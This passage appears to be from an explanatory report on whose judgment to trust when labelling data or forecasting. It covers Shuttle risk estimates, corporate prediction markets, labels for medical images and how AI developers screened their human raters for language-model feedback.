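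The climate questions suggest that optimism may explain this result. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which helped them only in AI, where progress was fast. The AI experts may well have understood their field better, but four questions about one rapid advance aren't enough to distinguish understanding from optimism.

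An earlier contest gives some evidence that AI researchers learn from feedback. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores and compared them with the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Both groups could see the first year's results, so feedback alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have better understood what those results meant for the next year.

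The pooled predictions of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, and Steinhardt's own forecasts were among the best calibrated in that contest. Despite their record in other subjects, the superforecasters did poorly in a field that was changing unusually fast. The simple rules have a similar weakness, since a forecast of no change is least accurate when change is rapid.

There may be no useful test yet of whose judgment to trust on long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions about the following three years and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. The most and least accurate forecasters held a similar range of views on those risks, so their short-range accuracy did not help to settle whose long-range estimates were right.

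## Engineers, employees and neighbours as forecasters

The academics who forecast experiments had no reason to aim too high or too low, but people inside an organization often have one. An engineer's job may depend on a project looking safe, and a shopkeeper may want her cousin to get a grant. These people are close to what they judge and may know a great deal about it, but they don't always report what they believe.

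### Estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk

In January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch because a rubber O-ring seal had failed in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. All seven crew members died. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

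NASA flew the shuttle until 2011, completing 133 successful missions and losing two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia (Jones, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*). The chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been 39% if the engineers' figure had been right for every flight, and about one in a million if the managers' figure had been.

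The engineers' estimates were much closer than the managers', but were probably far too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of experience to work out how dangerous the shuttle had been at each stage. Such a model lists the ways an accident could happen, estimates the chance of each and adds them up. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, gives the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. In *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, Pearlman (2011) quotes a newspaper report giving the risk as 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

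| Estimate | Chance of losing the shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Consultants using engineering judgment, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| Outside analyst using more data, 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| Flight record, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |
| Looking back at the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Looking back at the last flights | About 1 in 90 |

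The retrospective figures are estimates too, and people who know how two shuttles were lost may overrate the dangers. The first 25 flights alone can't show how high the risk was. If the risk of loss was 1 in 10 per flight, NASA had a 27% chance of losing at most one shuttle in those flights, and if it was 1 in 100, NASA had a 22% chance of losing at least one.

If the retrospective figures are roughly right, the best early estimate in the table came from an outsider who relied more on failure data. The range safety officer, whose job included planning for rocket accidents, had also looked at the record. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, which still means about 1 in 25 for a shuttle with two boosters. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed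 vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0."

Working on the shuttle, engineers saw problems that managers discounted, but they couldn't learn from that work how often rockets fail. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have understated the risk by a factor of five, mainly because nobody yet appreciated how dangerous O-ring failures and loose insulating foam could be.

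The engineers also disagreed about the main engines, which Feynman asked about separately, partly in informal interviews. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers were closest to the engines and had the most to lose from a high estimate, but they may have been right. Neither of the two shuttle losses was caused by a main engine. If the estimates are read as chances of losing the shuttle, the chance of that record was 99% at 1 in 10,000, 64% at 1 in 300 and 26% at 1 in 100.

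### How an estimate changes on its way up

Feynman had two explanations for the managers' figure. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success to keep its funding, or managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. Both could be true, and no single person needs to have told a large lie. If an engineer believes the risk is 1 in 100, and each of three layers of managers reports a tenth of the risk it was told, the head of the organization hears 1 in 100,000.

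People can also reinterpret evidence without changing the numbers. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when the damage was a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

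The standard slipped in a similar way after engineers found cracks in the blades of an engine pump. American aviation rules count a cracked blade as a failure. NASA counted only blades that broke completely, so it could say that no engine had failed. A manager who reads "no failures" in a summary can't tell that the definition has changed.

*Space Shuttle*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes managers who tried to resolve potentially serious problems internally rather than tell higher levels. According to Jones, the formal launch process also required quantitative data to cancel a flight, and engineers' concerns were not enough. Nurses who sense that a patient is getting worse but can't say why would have the same difficulty under such a rule.

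Pressure could also come from above. Jones describes a shuttle risk study, apparently the one from 1982, whose historical data gave the boosters a failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 instead. The Air Force complained that the study had set its data aside and assigned risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction." The shuttle had weak political support, and a high official risk estimate could have threatened its funding.

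The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarizes, expected to find that managers had broken the rules but concluded that they had followed them. Each flight that returned with damaged O-rings made the damage seem more normal, and the structure of the organization hid how serious it was. If she is right, more honest managers would not have been enough.

Managers had some reason to distrust pessimistic numbers. During the Apollo programme, a NASA risk analysis put the chance of success at less than 5%, and the head of the agency stopped such analyses because he feared the numbers would do "irreparable harm." NASA then landed crews on the Moon in six of seven attempts and lost nobody in space. But Jones thinks everyone took extraordinary care because they knew the danger, so the warnings may have helped prevent the failures they predicted.

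### How employees' trades become a forecast

A prediction market lets employees report what they expect without going through their managers. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and a company they called Firm X. Their fuller 2013 draft identifies Firm X as Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. Cowgill had helped start Google's markets while working there.

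Suppose a firm wants to know whether a product will launch on time. It creates a share that pays 1 unit of play money if the product launches on time and nothing otherwise. If the share costs 0.50, an employee who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 0.20 by buying, while one who thinks it is 30% expects to gain by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so once trading settles, the firm can read the price as a rough probability.

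Google's employees traded with one another. Ford and Koch used software that was always ready to buy or sell, which helps when traders are few. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.50, the software's pricing rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−q/b)),

where p is the price, q is the number of shares traders have bought minus the number they have sold, and b sets how slowly the price moves. If b is 100, a trader who buys the first 50 shares moves the price from 0.50 to 0.62 and pays about 28 units. She gains 22 if the launch is on time and loses 28 if it is late, so the purchase makes sense only if she thinks the chance is above 56%.

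For weekly car sales, Ford used a share whose payout rose with the number of cars sold, so the share's price was a forecast. The rewards for trading well were modest. Google offered $10,000 in raffle prizes each quarter, Ford gave away a few $100 gift certificates, and Koch publicized the names of its best traders.

### Markets compared with the firms' experts

The test was hardest for Ford's markets, because the company already employed an expert to forecast sales for production planning. At Google and Koch, experts had only divided the possible results into equally likely ranges, or named a figure that the result was as likely to exceed as to fall below. Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the middle of those ranges, or the named figure, as the expert's forecast, then compared the average squared errors of the expert and market forecasts.

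| Firm and subject | Market's error divided by expert's | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales | 0.74 | .10 |
| Google, demand for its products | 0.73 | < .001 |
| Koch, economic figures in ranges | 0.92 | .002 |
| Koch, economic figures above or below a threshold | 0.91 | .002 |

The markets did better in all four comparisons, though squaring the errors makes the gains look larger than they were. The typical error was about 14% smaller at Ford and 4 or 5% smaller at Koch. The Ford result could also be due to chance, since it covers only six vehicle lines over 13 weeks. At Google and Koch, traders could see the ranges or threshold the expert had chosen, so they began with the expert's opinion and had up to a day to improve on it.

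Ford's expert also had knowledge that the market price did not reflect. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the combination of the two forecasts that best predicted sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38. The expert's weight would have been close to zero if traders had known everything the expert knew. Very few traders could see the official forecast, so Ford would probably have done best by using both.

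Ford's employees did poorly at predicting what customers would like. The company asked them to trade on whether focus groups would show enough interest in possible features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. Prices were about 11 percentage points too high on average, and the focus groups almost never showed enough interest in features that divided the employees. The traders, who came from departments such as engineering and vehicle design, knew the cars well, but they had to predict how buyers would react. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could study only the first 15 days of these markets, so the traders had little time to learn from their mistakes.

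None of these comparisons isolates the effect of closeness. A market pools many people's opinions, and pooling alone made the academics' forecasts much more accurate than most of their individual ones.

### Optimism about one's own projects

Google's traders were too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time, overpricing shares in an on-time finish by about 24 percentage points. They showed no significant optimism about product quality or demand, and they were too pessimistic about outside news. Koch's markets, which dealt almost entirely with outside events, showed very little bias of any kind.

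Employees may have traded to make their own projects look good, since Google displayed the prices on its internal home page. But many were probably sincere. When Google's share price rose 2%, the prices of outcomes that were good for the company were 3 or 4 percentage points higher the next day. An employee who wanted to mislead management would have no obvious reason to follow the stock market. New employees, most of them straight from university, were also more optimistic than others. By the end of the study the optimistic bias had disappeared, as experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful traders dropped out.

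Project members' returns were 1.3 percentage points lower than those of other traders, with a standard error of 4.6, so it is unclear whether working on a project helped or hurt people's forecasts of it. Friends of project members leaned towards optimism. Software engineers in general had returns about 9 percentage points higher than other employees (standard error 3.3). Most of them presumably understood the work without having a stake in the particular project.

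Cowgill and Zitzewitz did not compare managers with junior staff, so their study can't show whether rank mattered. Past profits did predict later profits at all three firms, which suggests that a trader's record is worth knowing whatever their job.

In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found strong correlations between the trades of Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another. Ten raters from one room may therefore provide much less independent information than ten who rarely talk to each other.

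### Neighbours who ranked one another's businesses

Lenders made small loans to more than 139 million households in poorer countries in 2018, but often knew little about which borrowers had the most potential. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials on poverty, suggests in its summary *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs* that friends, relatives and colleagues might know. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested this idea in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*. Their sample included 1,345 households in nine neighbourhoods on the outskirts of Amravati, a city in the Indian state of Maharashtra.

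Owners of very small businesses ranked their neighbours' businesses, and the researchers then gave cash grants to some owners at random. A lender wants to know a business's marginal return to capital, which is how much extra profit it would make from extra money. Neighbours might instead pick out businesses that are already doing well. The random grants dealt with this problem because the researchers could compare owners who received money with equally ranked owners who did not.

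The average return was 9.4% a month, so $100 of extra capital would add $9.40 to monthly profit. Hussam and colleagues estimate a return of 24% to 30% for owners whom the community ranked in the top third. If the thirds were equal in size, the other owners' average return would have been between about −1% and 2%. In an earlier version of the paper (2020), Hussam and colleagues could not distinguish returns in the middle and bottom thirds from zero. Nearly all the gain therefore seems to have come from the businesses that neighbours ranked highest.

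Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reanalysed the data and found that the results held when they treated extreme values differently or divided the owners into quarters. This makes an analytical error less likely, but does not show that neighbours elsewhere would do as well. The Indian returns show that neighbours knew something useful, but not that they knew more than an experienced lender would. In Ghana, Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026), in *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes*, report early evidence that business owners who meet through support programmes also learn things about one another that could help direct grants and training.

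Neighbours distorted their answers when they could influence who got the money, and they tended to favour family and friends. Letting other participants hear each person's report helped, as did small payments for reports that matched the community's consensus.

Paying people when their answers agree can encourage honesty even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a woman thinks that the tea stall on her street would make the best use of a grant. Neighbours who see the same stall probably think so too, so she is more likely to be paid if she names it than if she names her cousin's shop. But if she alone knows that the stall's owner is about to move away, the payment gives her a reason to name the stall anyway. A developer who pays raters for agreeing with one another also gives them a reason to withhold what only they know.

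### Who hears the answer

The effect of an audience on people's honesty probably depends on who is in it. A neighbour who exaggerates her cousin's talent risks embarrassment in front of people who know the cousin. An engineer speaking in front of a manager who wants to protect a launch may have more to fear from giving an honest, high estimate of the risk than from understating it.

A market shows the group's forecast without anyone having to deliver bad news in person, but managers may still not welcome it. One senior Google executive took it well. The company had failed for six quarters to hire someone to lead an important new effort, and employees had bet heavily against success. The executive joked about the lack of flattery, changed the plans and made the hire the next quarter.

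Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers had a market closed or limited after traders forecast trouble with a project. One of the projects became a well-known disaster. The managers may have wanted to keep their work from being judged early, but they may also have already known about the problem, or worried that the prices would create inside information about the company's shares. Wolfram (2015) interviewed several dozen executives for *Have Corporate Prediction Markets Had Their Heyday?* and found that managers' lack of trust often held such markets back.

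In 2004 NASA set up a technical authority for safety, giving people with safety concerns a separate route for raising them. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, credits it with improving the appeal path for dissenting opinions. Feynman had already found a good example of independence in the shuttle's software testing. A separate group tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious.

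AI developers face a similar choice when they ask their own engineers whether a model is safe to release. The engineers who built the model know it best but may want it to succeed. Outsiders have less reason to give biased answers, though they may miss problems. Google's results suggest that developers should also ask engineers from other teams, who understand the work but have less at stake.

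## Who labels medical images: specialists, panels or patients

Patients with advanced cancer were worse than doctors and nurses at predicting how long they would live, but nobody knows better than a patient how much their knee hurts. Developers of AI systems that read medical images usually train them on specialists' labels. In a 2021 study, researchers at several American universities and Microsoft instead trained a system on patients' reports of pain.

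In knee osteoarthritis, the joint gradually breaks down. Radiologists grade the severity of the disease on an X-ray with the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 for a normal knee to 4 for severe disease. They look mainly for bony spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones. The scale's creators developed it in the 1950s in white British populations.

Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans whose X-rays have the same grade. Stress, isolation or other causes outside the knee could explain the difference, or the knee could have damage that the grade doesn't capture. The cause affects treatment, because surgery and physiotherapy help only with what is wrong in the knee.

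The researchers used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The data included 36,369 observations from 4,172 people. Each observation paired an X-ray with the patient's pain score for one knee. The score comes from a questionnaire about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, and runs from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). The researchers trained a neural network to predict the score from the X-ray alone, then tested it on 1,295 patients whose data they had held back.

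Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse than other patients, almost all of whom were white. To see how much of this gap a measure of severity could account for, the researchers fitted the equation

pain score = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × severity,

where b is the gap that remains between Black patients and others with equally severe disease. They did the same for patients with incomes under $50,000 and for those without a college degree.

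| Measure of severity | Racial gap remaining | Share of racial gap explained | Share of income gap | Share of education gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% (3–16%) | 16% | 8% |
| Model trained on pain | 6.1 points | 43% (33–56%) | 32% | 30% |

The model explained nearly five times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. But more than half of the gap remained, so *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result by describing a model that "eliminated" racial disparities. The model also predicted individual pain poorly, explaining 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

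### Pain with causes outside the knee

One objection is that a pain score reflects a patient's whole life. Giving the network only X-rays limits this problem but doesn't remove it, because an X-ray can also contain clues to a patient's weight, race or hospital. Dartmouth Health reports that its researchers used X-rays from the same collection to train models that "predicted" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. A knee can't show what someone avoids eating or drinking, so the models must have been using other patterns in the data.

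The pain researchers had checked for such shortcuts in several ways. One was to make heatmaps of the parts of the image that most influenced the network, and these highlighted the joint. The heatmaps are weak reassurance, because *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the bean predictions came with heatmaps too.

Their statistical checks are more convincing. The slope relating reported pain to the network's prediction was 0.94, where 0 would mean the prediction was useless. It fell only to 0.83 when they adjusted for race, income and education, and to 0.77 when they adjusted for factors such as age, sex, body mass index and recruitment site. It was 0.95 when they adjusted for 19 features radiologists had recorded, so the network's prediction included information those features did not capture. They also trained the network on four recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth,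 repeating this for each site. On average it still explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade.

These checks make it likely that the network found real signs of painful damage, but they don't show that the whole 43% comes from the knee. If the network could partly recognize a patient's race from the X-ray, its predictions would account for some of the racial gap whether or not it detected damage. The researchers also trained a network on data from no Black patients, so it couldn't learn directly that Black patients report more pain. It explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The diverse groups may have helped these networks learn about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, as the researchers believe, or may have let them use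 race as a shortcut. It is hard to tell which, because the researchers could not identify the features the network used.

### What specialists gained by discussing their disagreements

Patients can't report every sign of disease. In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. One early sign is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall. Patients can't feel it, and in a photograph it looks much like a speck of dust on the camera lens, so highly trained people are a good choice to label these images.

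*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared several ways of grading 1,813 photographs of the eye on a five-step scale. Three retinal specialists graded every photograph separately, then discussed each disagreement until they agreed. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion. The table shows how many cases each method found, out of those the specialists finally graded moderate or worse.

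| Who graded | Cases found |
|---|---|
| One ophthalmologist | 75–76% |
| One retinal specialist | 74–82% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 84% |
| Majority of three retinal specialists | 88% |

Specialist training made little difference to individual graders. Two of the three specialists found slightly fewer cases than any of the ophthalmologists, even though the specialists had helped to set the standard. Majority voting helped more, and discussion uncovered the 12% of cases that the specialists' vote had missed. If only one of three people notices a microaneurysm, a vote discards it, but in a discussion that person can point it out. Krause and colleagues did not have the ophthalmologists discuss their disagreements, so their results support discussion more clearly than they support specialists.

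Krause and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained their AI model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades. They used consensus labels only to choose settings such as image resolution, on 3,737 images, and for the final test. The model's C statistic for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an earlier Google model. But the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design. The researchers never built the same model with and without the consensus labels, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from them.

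The consensus labels did make it easier to see which changes helped. Sharper images improved the detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1% when measured against the specialists' majority vote, but raised the C statistic from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against their consensus. A microaneurysm might fill one pixel or less in the older model's images and about seven in the new one's. Of the 125 photographs that the specialists later agreed showed mild disease, the majority vote had marked 58 as healthy, so a model that correctly spotted microaneurysms in them would have been marked wrong.

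Krause and colleagues did not check any of these labels against patients' later sight. The labels record how specialists agreed to read a photograph, and some of that agreement was convention. To judge swelling near the centre of the retina, which a flat photograph can't show properly, the specialists looked for fatty deposits nearby. Some had been counting deposits up to twice as far from the centre as others did. They settled on a common rule through discussion, but discussion couldn't establish which rule better predicts sight loss.

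### High scores and disappointed radiologists

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months in 2019 while its managers, most of whom were practising radiologists, tested five AI tools. The tools came with impressive C statistics. One had scored 0.93 for finding cancer on mammograms, 0.11 above radiologists, and another 0.99 for judging from a hand X-ray whether a child's bones were developing normally. But none met expectations in the hospital's own trials. One manager complained that the brain tumour tool's outline included "half the scalp."

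As the managers looked for reasons, they realized that the labels left out radiologists' know-how, the working habits that let them reach a verdict they can rely on. The labels recorded only the verdict itself, which Lebovitz and colleagues call know-what. A radiologist who reads a mammogram compares it with the patient's earlier ones, considers her history and can order an ultrasound or a biopsy if in doubt. The breast ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images. In the study behind the mammogram tool, readers worked without earlier images so that the comparison with the machine would be fair, although radiologists would regard that as malpractice in everyday work.

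Much of this know-how depends on contact with the case. The experts who labelled images for these tools may have had as much training as the hospital's radiologists, but they often had less information about the patient.

The managers also found that their own standard had problems. When they examined a brain tumour outline that the hospital's trial had used as the correct answer, they found patches in it and could not agree on how to draw it. Radiologists judge bone age with different reference atlases, so the bone age tool may simply have learned a different convention from theirs.

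For this reason, the trials don't establish how bad the tools were. The mammogram tool's labels came from biopsy results, but the hospital scored the tool against one radiologist's opinion. When the two disagreed, the tool may have been right, and one manager acknowledged that the radiologist was wrong in many cases. The hospital moved forward with the tools for brain tumours, bone age and urgent chest X-rays. It was less clear what would happen to the two breast tools, whose developers had used biopsies or follow-up as labels. The managers accepted an imperfect tumour tool partly because their existing way of measuring tumours was so poor.

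AI systems have improved a lot since 2019, but training and testing a stronger model on the same labels still can't show whether the labels were right.

### Labels that miss what the image misses

Even a unanimous panel can't label disease that doesn't show up in the image. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 34 of them (77%), the labels came from people who had read the same image as the system, or their source was unclear. When researchers checked images against tissue from human cadavers, a single digital X-ray had shown only 27% of the diseased roots, while a three-dimensional CT scan had shown 89%.

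One commercial system found 92.3% of cases when people reading the same X-rays supplied the labels, but only 47.9% when the labels came from CT scans. The limits of X-rays could account for most of that drop. In living patients, dental X-rays show about 55% of the disease visible on CT. A system that found 92% of those cases and no others would score well against the readers' labels but find only about 51% of the disease visible on CT (0.92 × 0.55). A system might also detect faint signs of disease that human readers miss, but these detections would be scored as false alarms if those readers supplied the labels.

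The same weakness affects other fields. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy* reviewed AI systems for detecting bleeding in video from a swallowed camera. It found no study that had checked its labels against clinical outcomes or against a bleeding source confirmed by surgery or endoscopy.

Experts also disagree about whether an image shows any disease. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 120 chest X-rays from two widely used collections. In 40 of the 47 cases where they disagreed with each other, one agreed with the disease on the label while the other saw nothing wrong or couldn't make out the disease.

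Changing the labels can change a study's conclusion. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, with and without help from an AI system. Measured against the collection's original labels, AI help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainees regrade the X-rays. This panel graded 23 of the X-rays as 1, meaning doubtful, although the study had deliberately excluded images originally given that grade. On the 27 clearer images, AI help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. The AI system had learned from labels in the original collection, so students could have been marked correct for copying its mistakes.

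The panel's labels may be no better than the originals. Before discussion, its three members agreed little on the five-grade scale (kappa 0.18), and two of them were still in training. If the original grades were similarly noisy, that could be one reason they explained so little of the racial gap in pain.

One response to disagreement among specialists is to keep it in the labels. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* trained a model on the spread of pathologists' opinions about each part of an image instead of the majority's choice. If seven out of ten pathologists assign one pattern and three assign another, the targets are 0.7 and 0.3. This preserves information that a majority vote would discard, but if all ten miss a tumour, the target is still wrong.

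### One knee with three correct labels

Suppose a radiologist gives a woman's knee a grade of 1, she reports severe pain, and she never has a knee replacement because she can't afford one. A developer could use the grade, the pain or the absence of surgery as the label for her X-ray. All three would be accurate, but a model would learn to predict something different from each.

| Source of the label | What a model with a high score can do | What can mislead it |
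|---|---|---|
| Specialists' reading | Match what specialists see in the image | Signs they overlook, conventions, disease the image can't show |
| Later outcome | Predict what happens to the patient | Treatment decisions, access to care, missing follow-up |
| Patient's report | Predict what the patient feels | Causes outside the organ, shortcuts in the image |

Specialists' labels suit a system meant to do specialists' work, such as sorting eye photographs for referral, but they can't show whether the specialists' scale leaves something out. *TRIAGE* warns that a model may seem accurate for a group of patients because it reproduces a bias in the labels. A model that copied the knee grade perfectly would have this problem if the grade misses damage that is more common in Black patients.

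People's decisions affect many outcomes, even though outcomes can seem more objective than labels. CONCERN, the warning system built on nurses' charting, learned partly from emergency calls that nurses had made. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* covers 33 studies and gives a median C statistic of 0.87 for models that predict surgery, compared with 0.79 for worsening symptoms and 0.78 for structural damage. But surgery depends partly on access to care. In the data behind the pain model, Black patients had more pain but about 22% lower odds of having knee surgery. A model trained to predict surgery could therefore underestimate their need because they had less access to care.

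A patient's report is the most direct label for pain, but it doesn't show what treatment would help. If surgeons used the pain model instead of the grade to judge severity, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers could not test whether those extra patients would benefit. A trial could test this by using patients' reports of their pain after surgery as the outcome.

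Developers can also combine labels. The knee researchers trained their network to reduce

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²,

where Y is the patient's pain score, the Cⱼ are the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, and the hats mark the network's predictions. The number λ sets how much the radiologists' labels count. They helped the network learn what matters medically in a knee X-ray, but the researchers chose λ and the other settings by how well the network predicted pain.

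## How developers of language models have chosen their raters

A chatbot answers questions about tax, poetry and chest pain, so its developer needs people who can judge all of these, whereas the developer of an X-ray system needs labels for only one kind of image. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly hired generalists but screened them in very different ways.

### Two ways to screen generalists

Ouyang and colleagues recruited their contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The researchers ranked a set of AI answers and flagged the sensitive ones themselves, then favoured candidates who made the same choices, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, with a soft cut-off of 6. Finally, candidates said which topics and cultural groups they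 felt able to judge.

The screen resembled a test with seed questions, except that the answers were the researchers' own opinions. It therefore selected people who judged as the researchers would, which suits what Coyne calls the extension role.

Screened raters agreed with one another less often than unscreened raters from the same suppliers, on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points) versus 77.3% (±1.3). Both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate. In another experiment, a reward model trained on some of the screened raters predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time and the other screened raters' choices 69.6% of the time. Raters therefore chose similarly between ordinary answers, and the screening may have made little difference to those choices. It may have mattered more for spotting sensitive content, which was its main purpose.

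Customers wrote about four-fifths of the prompts used to train the reward model, so these raters were mostly judging answers to other people's questions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could misread what a customer wanted.

Anthropic's raters were also the model's users. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers asked the model for help with a task of their own choosing, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

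The workers came mainly from Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept the workers who had the most sophisticated and varied ones. They did not filter anyone on agreement. They conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also judge the replies better, and writing was easier to check than judgment.

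This screen selects for fluent, curious and prolific writers, who may or may not judge replies well. Bai and colleagues later compared about 320 of the workers' choices with their own and found that they agreed only about 63% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. Two people would agree about 63% of the time if each picked the better reply three times out of four and their mistakes were unrelated. But the workers could also have been good judges with a different idea of helpfulness, since Anthropic had largely let them define it themselves.

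Neither screen tested whether raters could spot factual errors. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies containing broken web links. The reward model trained on their choices also scored a confident but wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". The explanation gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538, and the votes needed to win as 250 instead of 270. This was the worst case, and the researchers had written it themselves, so it was unlike the replies the reward model had learned from.

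### Why developers turned to professionals

In *Mercor Captures High-Skill AI Labor*, Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies for investors, says developers turned to expert raters mainly because work on medicine, law, finance and coding requires people who can catch subtle errors, rank answers and explain why one is better. For example, anyone can look up the number of electors, but far fewer people would notice that 780 mEq of bicarbonate is about five times the recommended first dose. The technology news site The Information reported a resulting boom for the companies that supply these raters. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes firms that contract with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade what AI models write.

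Credentials are probably also attractive because they are easy to verify. A developer can confirm a medical licence in minutes, but measuring how often a doctor is right requires a set of questions with known answers, and in many fields nobody has written one. Buyers seem to trust credentials too. Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* describes the firm's business as matching "certified experts" with projects that pay premium rates for their knowledge.

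Requiring a medical licence may effectively exclude people who couldn't recognize a dangerous dose, but be useless for choosing among doctors. Similarly, rank and citations did little to identify the best forecasters among established academics.

Professionals now often write rubrics as well as comparing answers. A comparison covers only two answers, while an AI judge can apply a finished rubric to thousands. This saves expensive expert time, but it makes the results depend heavily on which criteria the expert thought of. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three experts independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases and then marked the same AI answers. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two experts' rubrics typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria. On one case the experts' marks ranged from 0% to 100%. Since the experts were marking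 much the same answer, most of that gap must have come from differences in the rubrics' criteria and in how they gave partial credit.

### Recruitment and pay at Mercor

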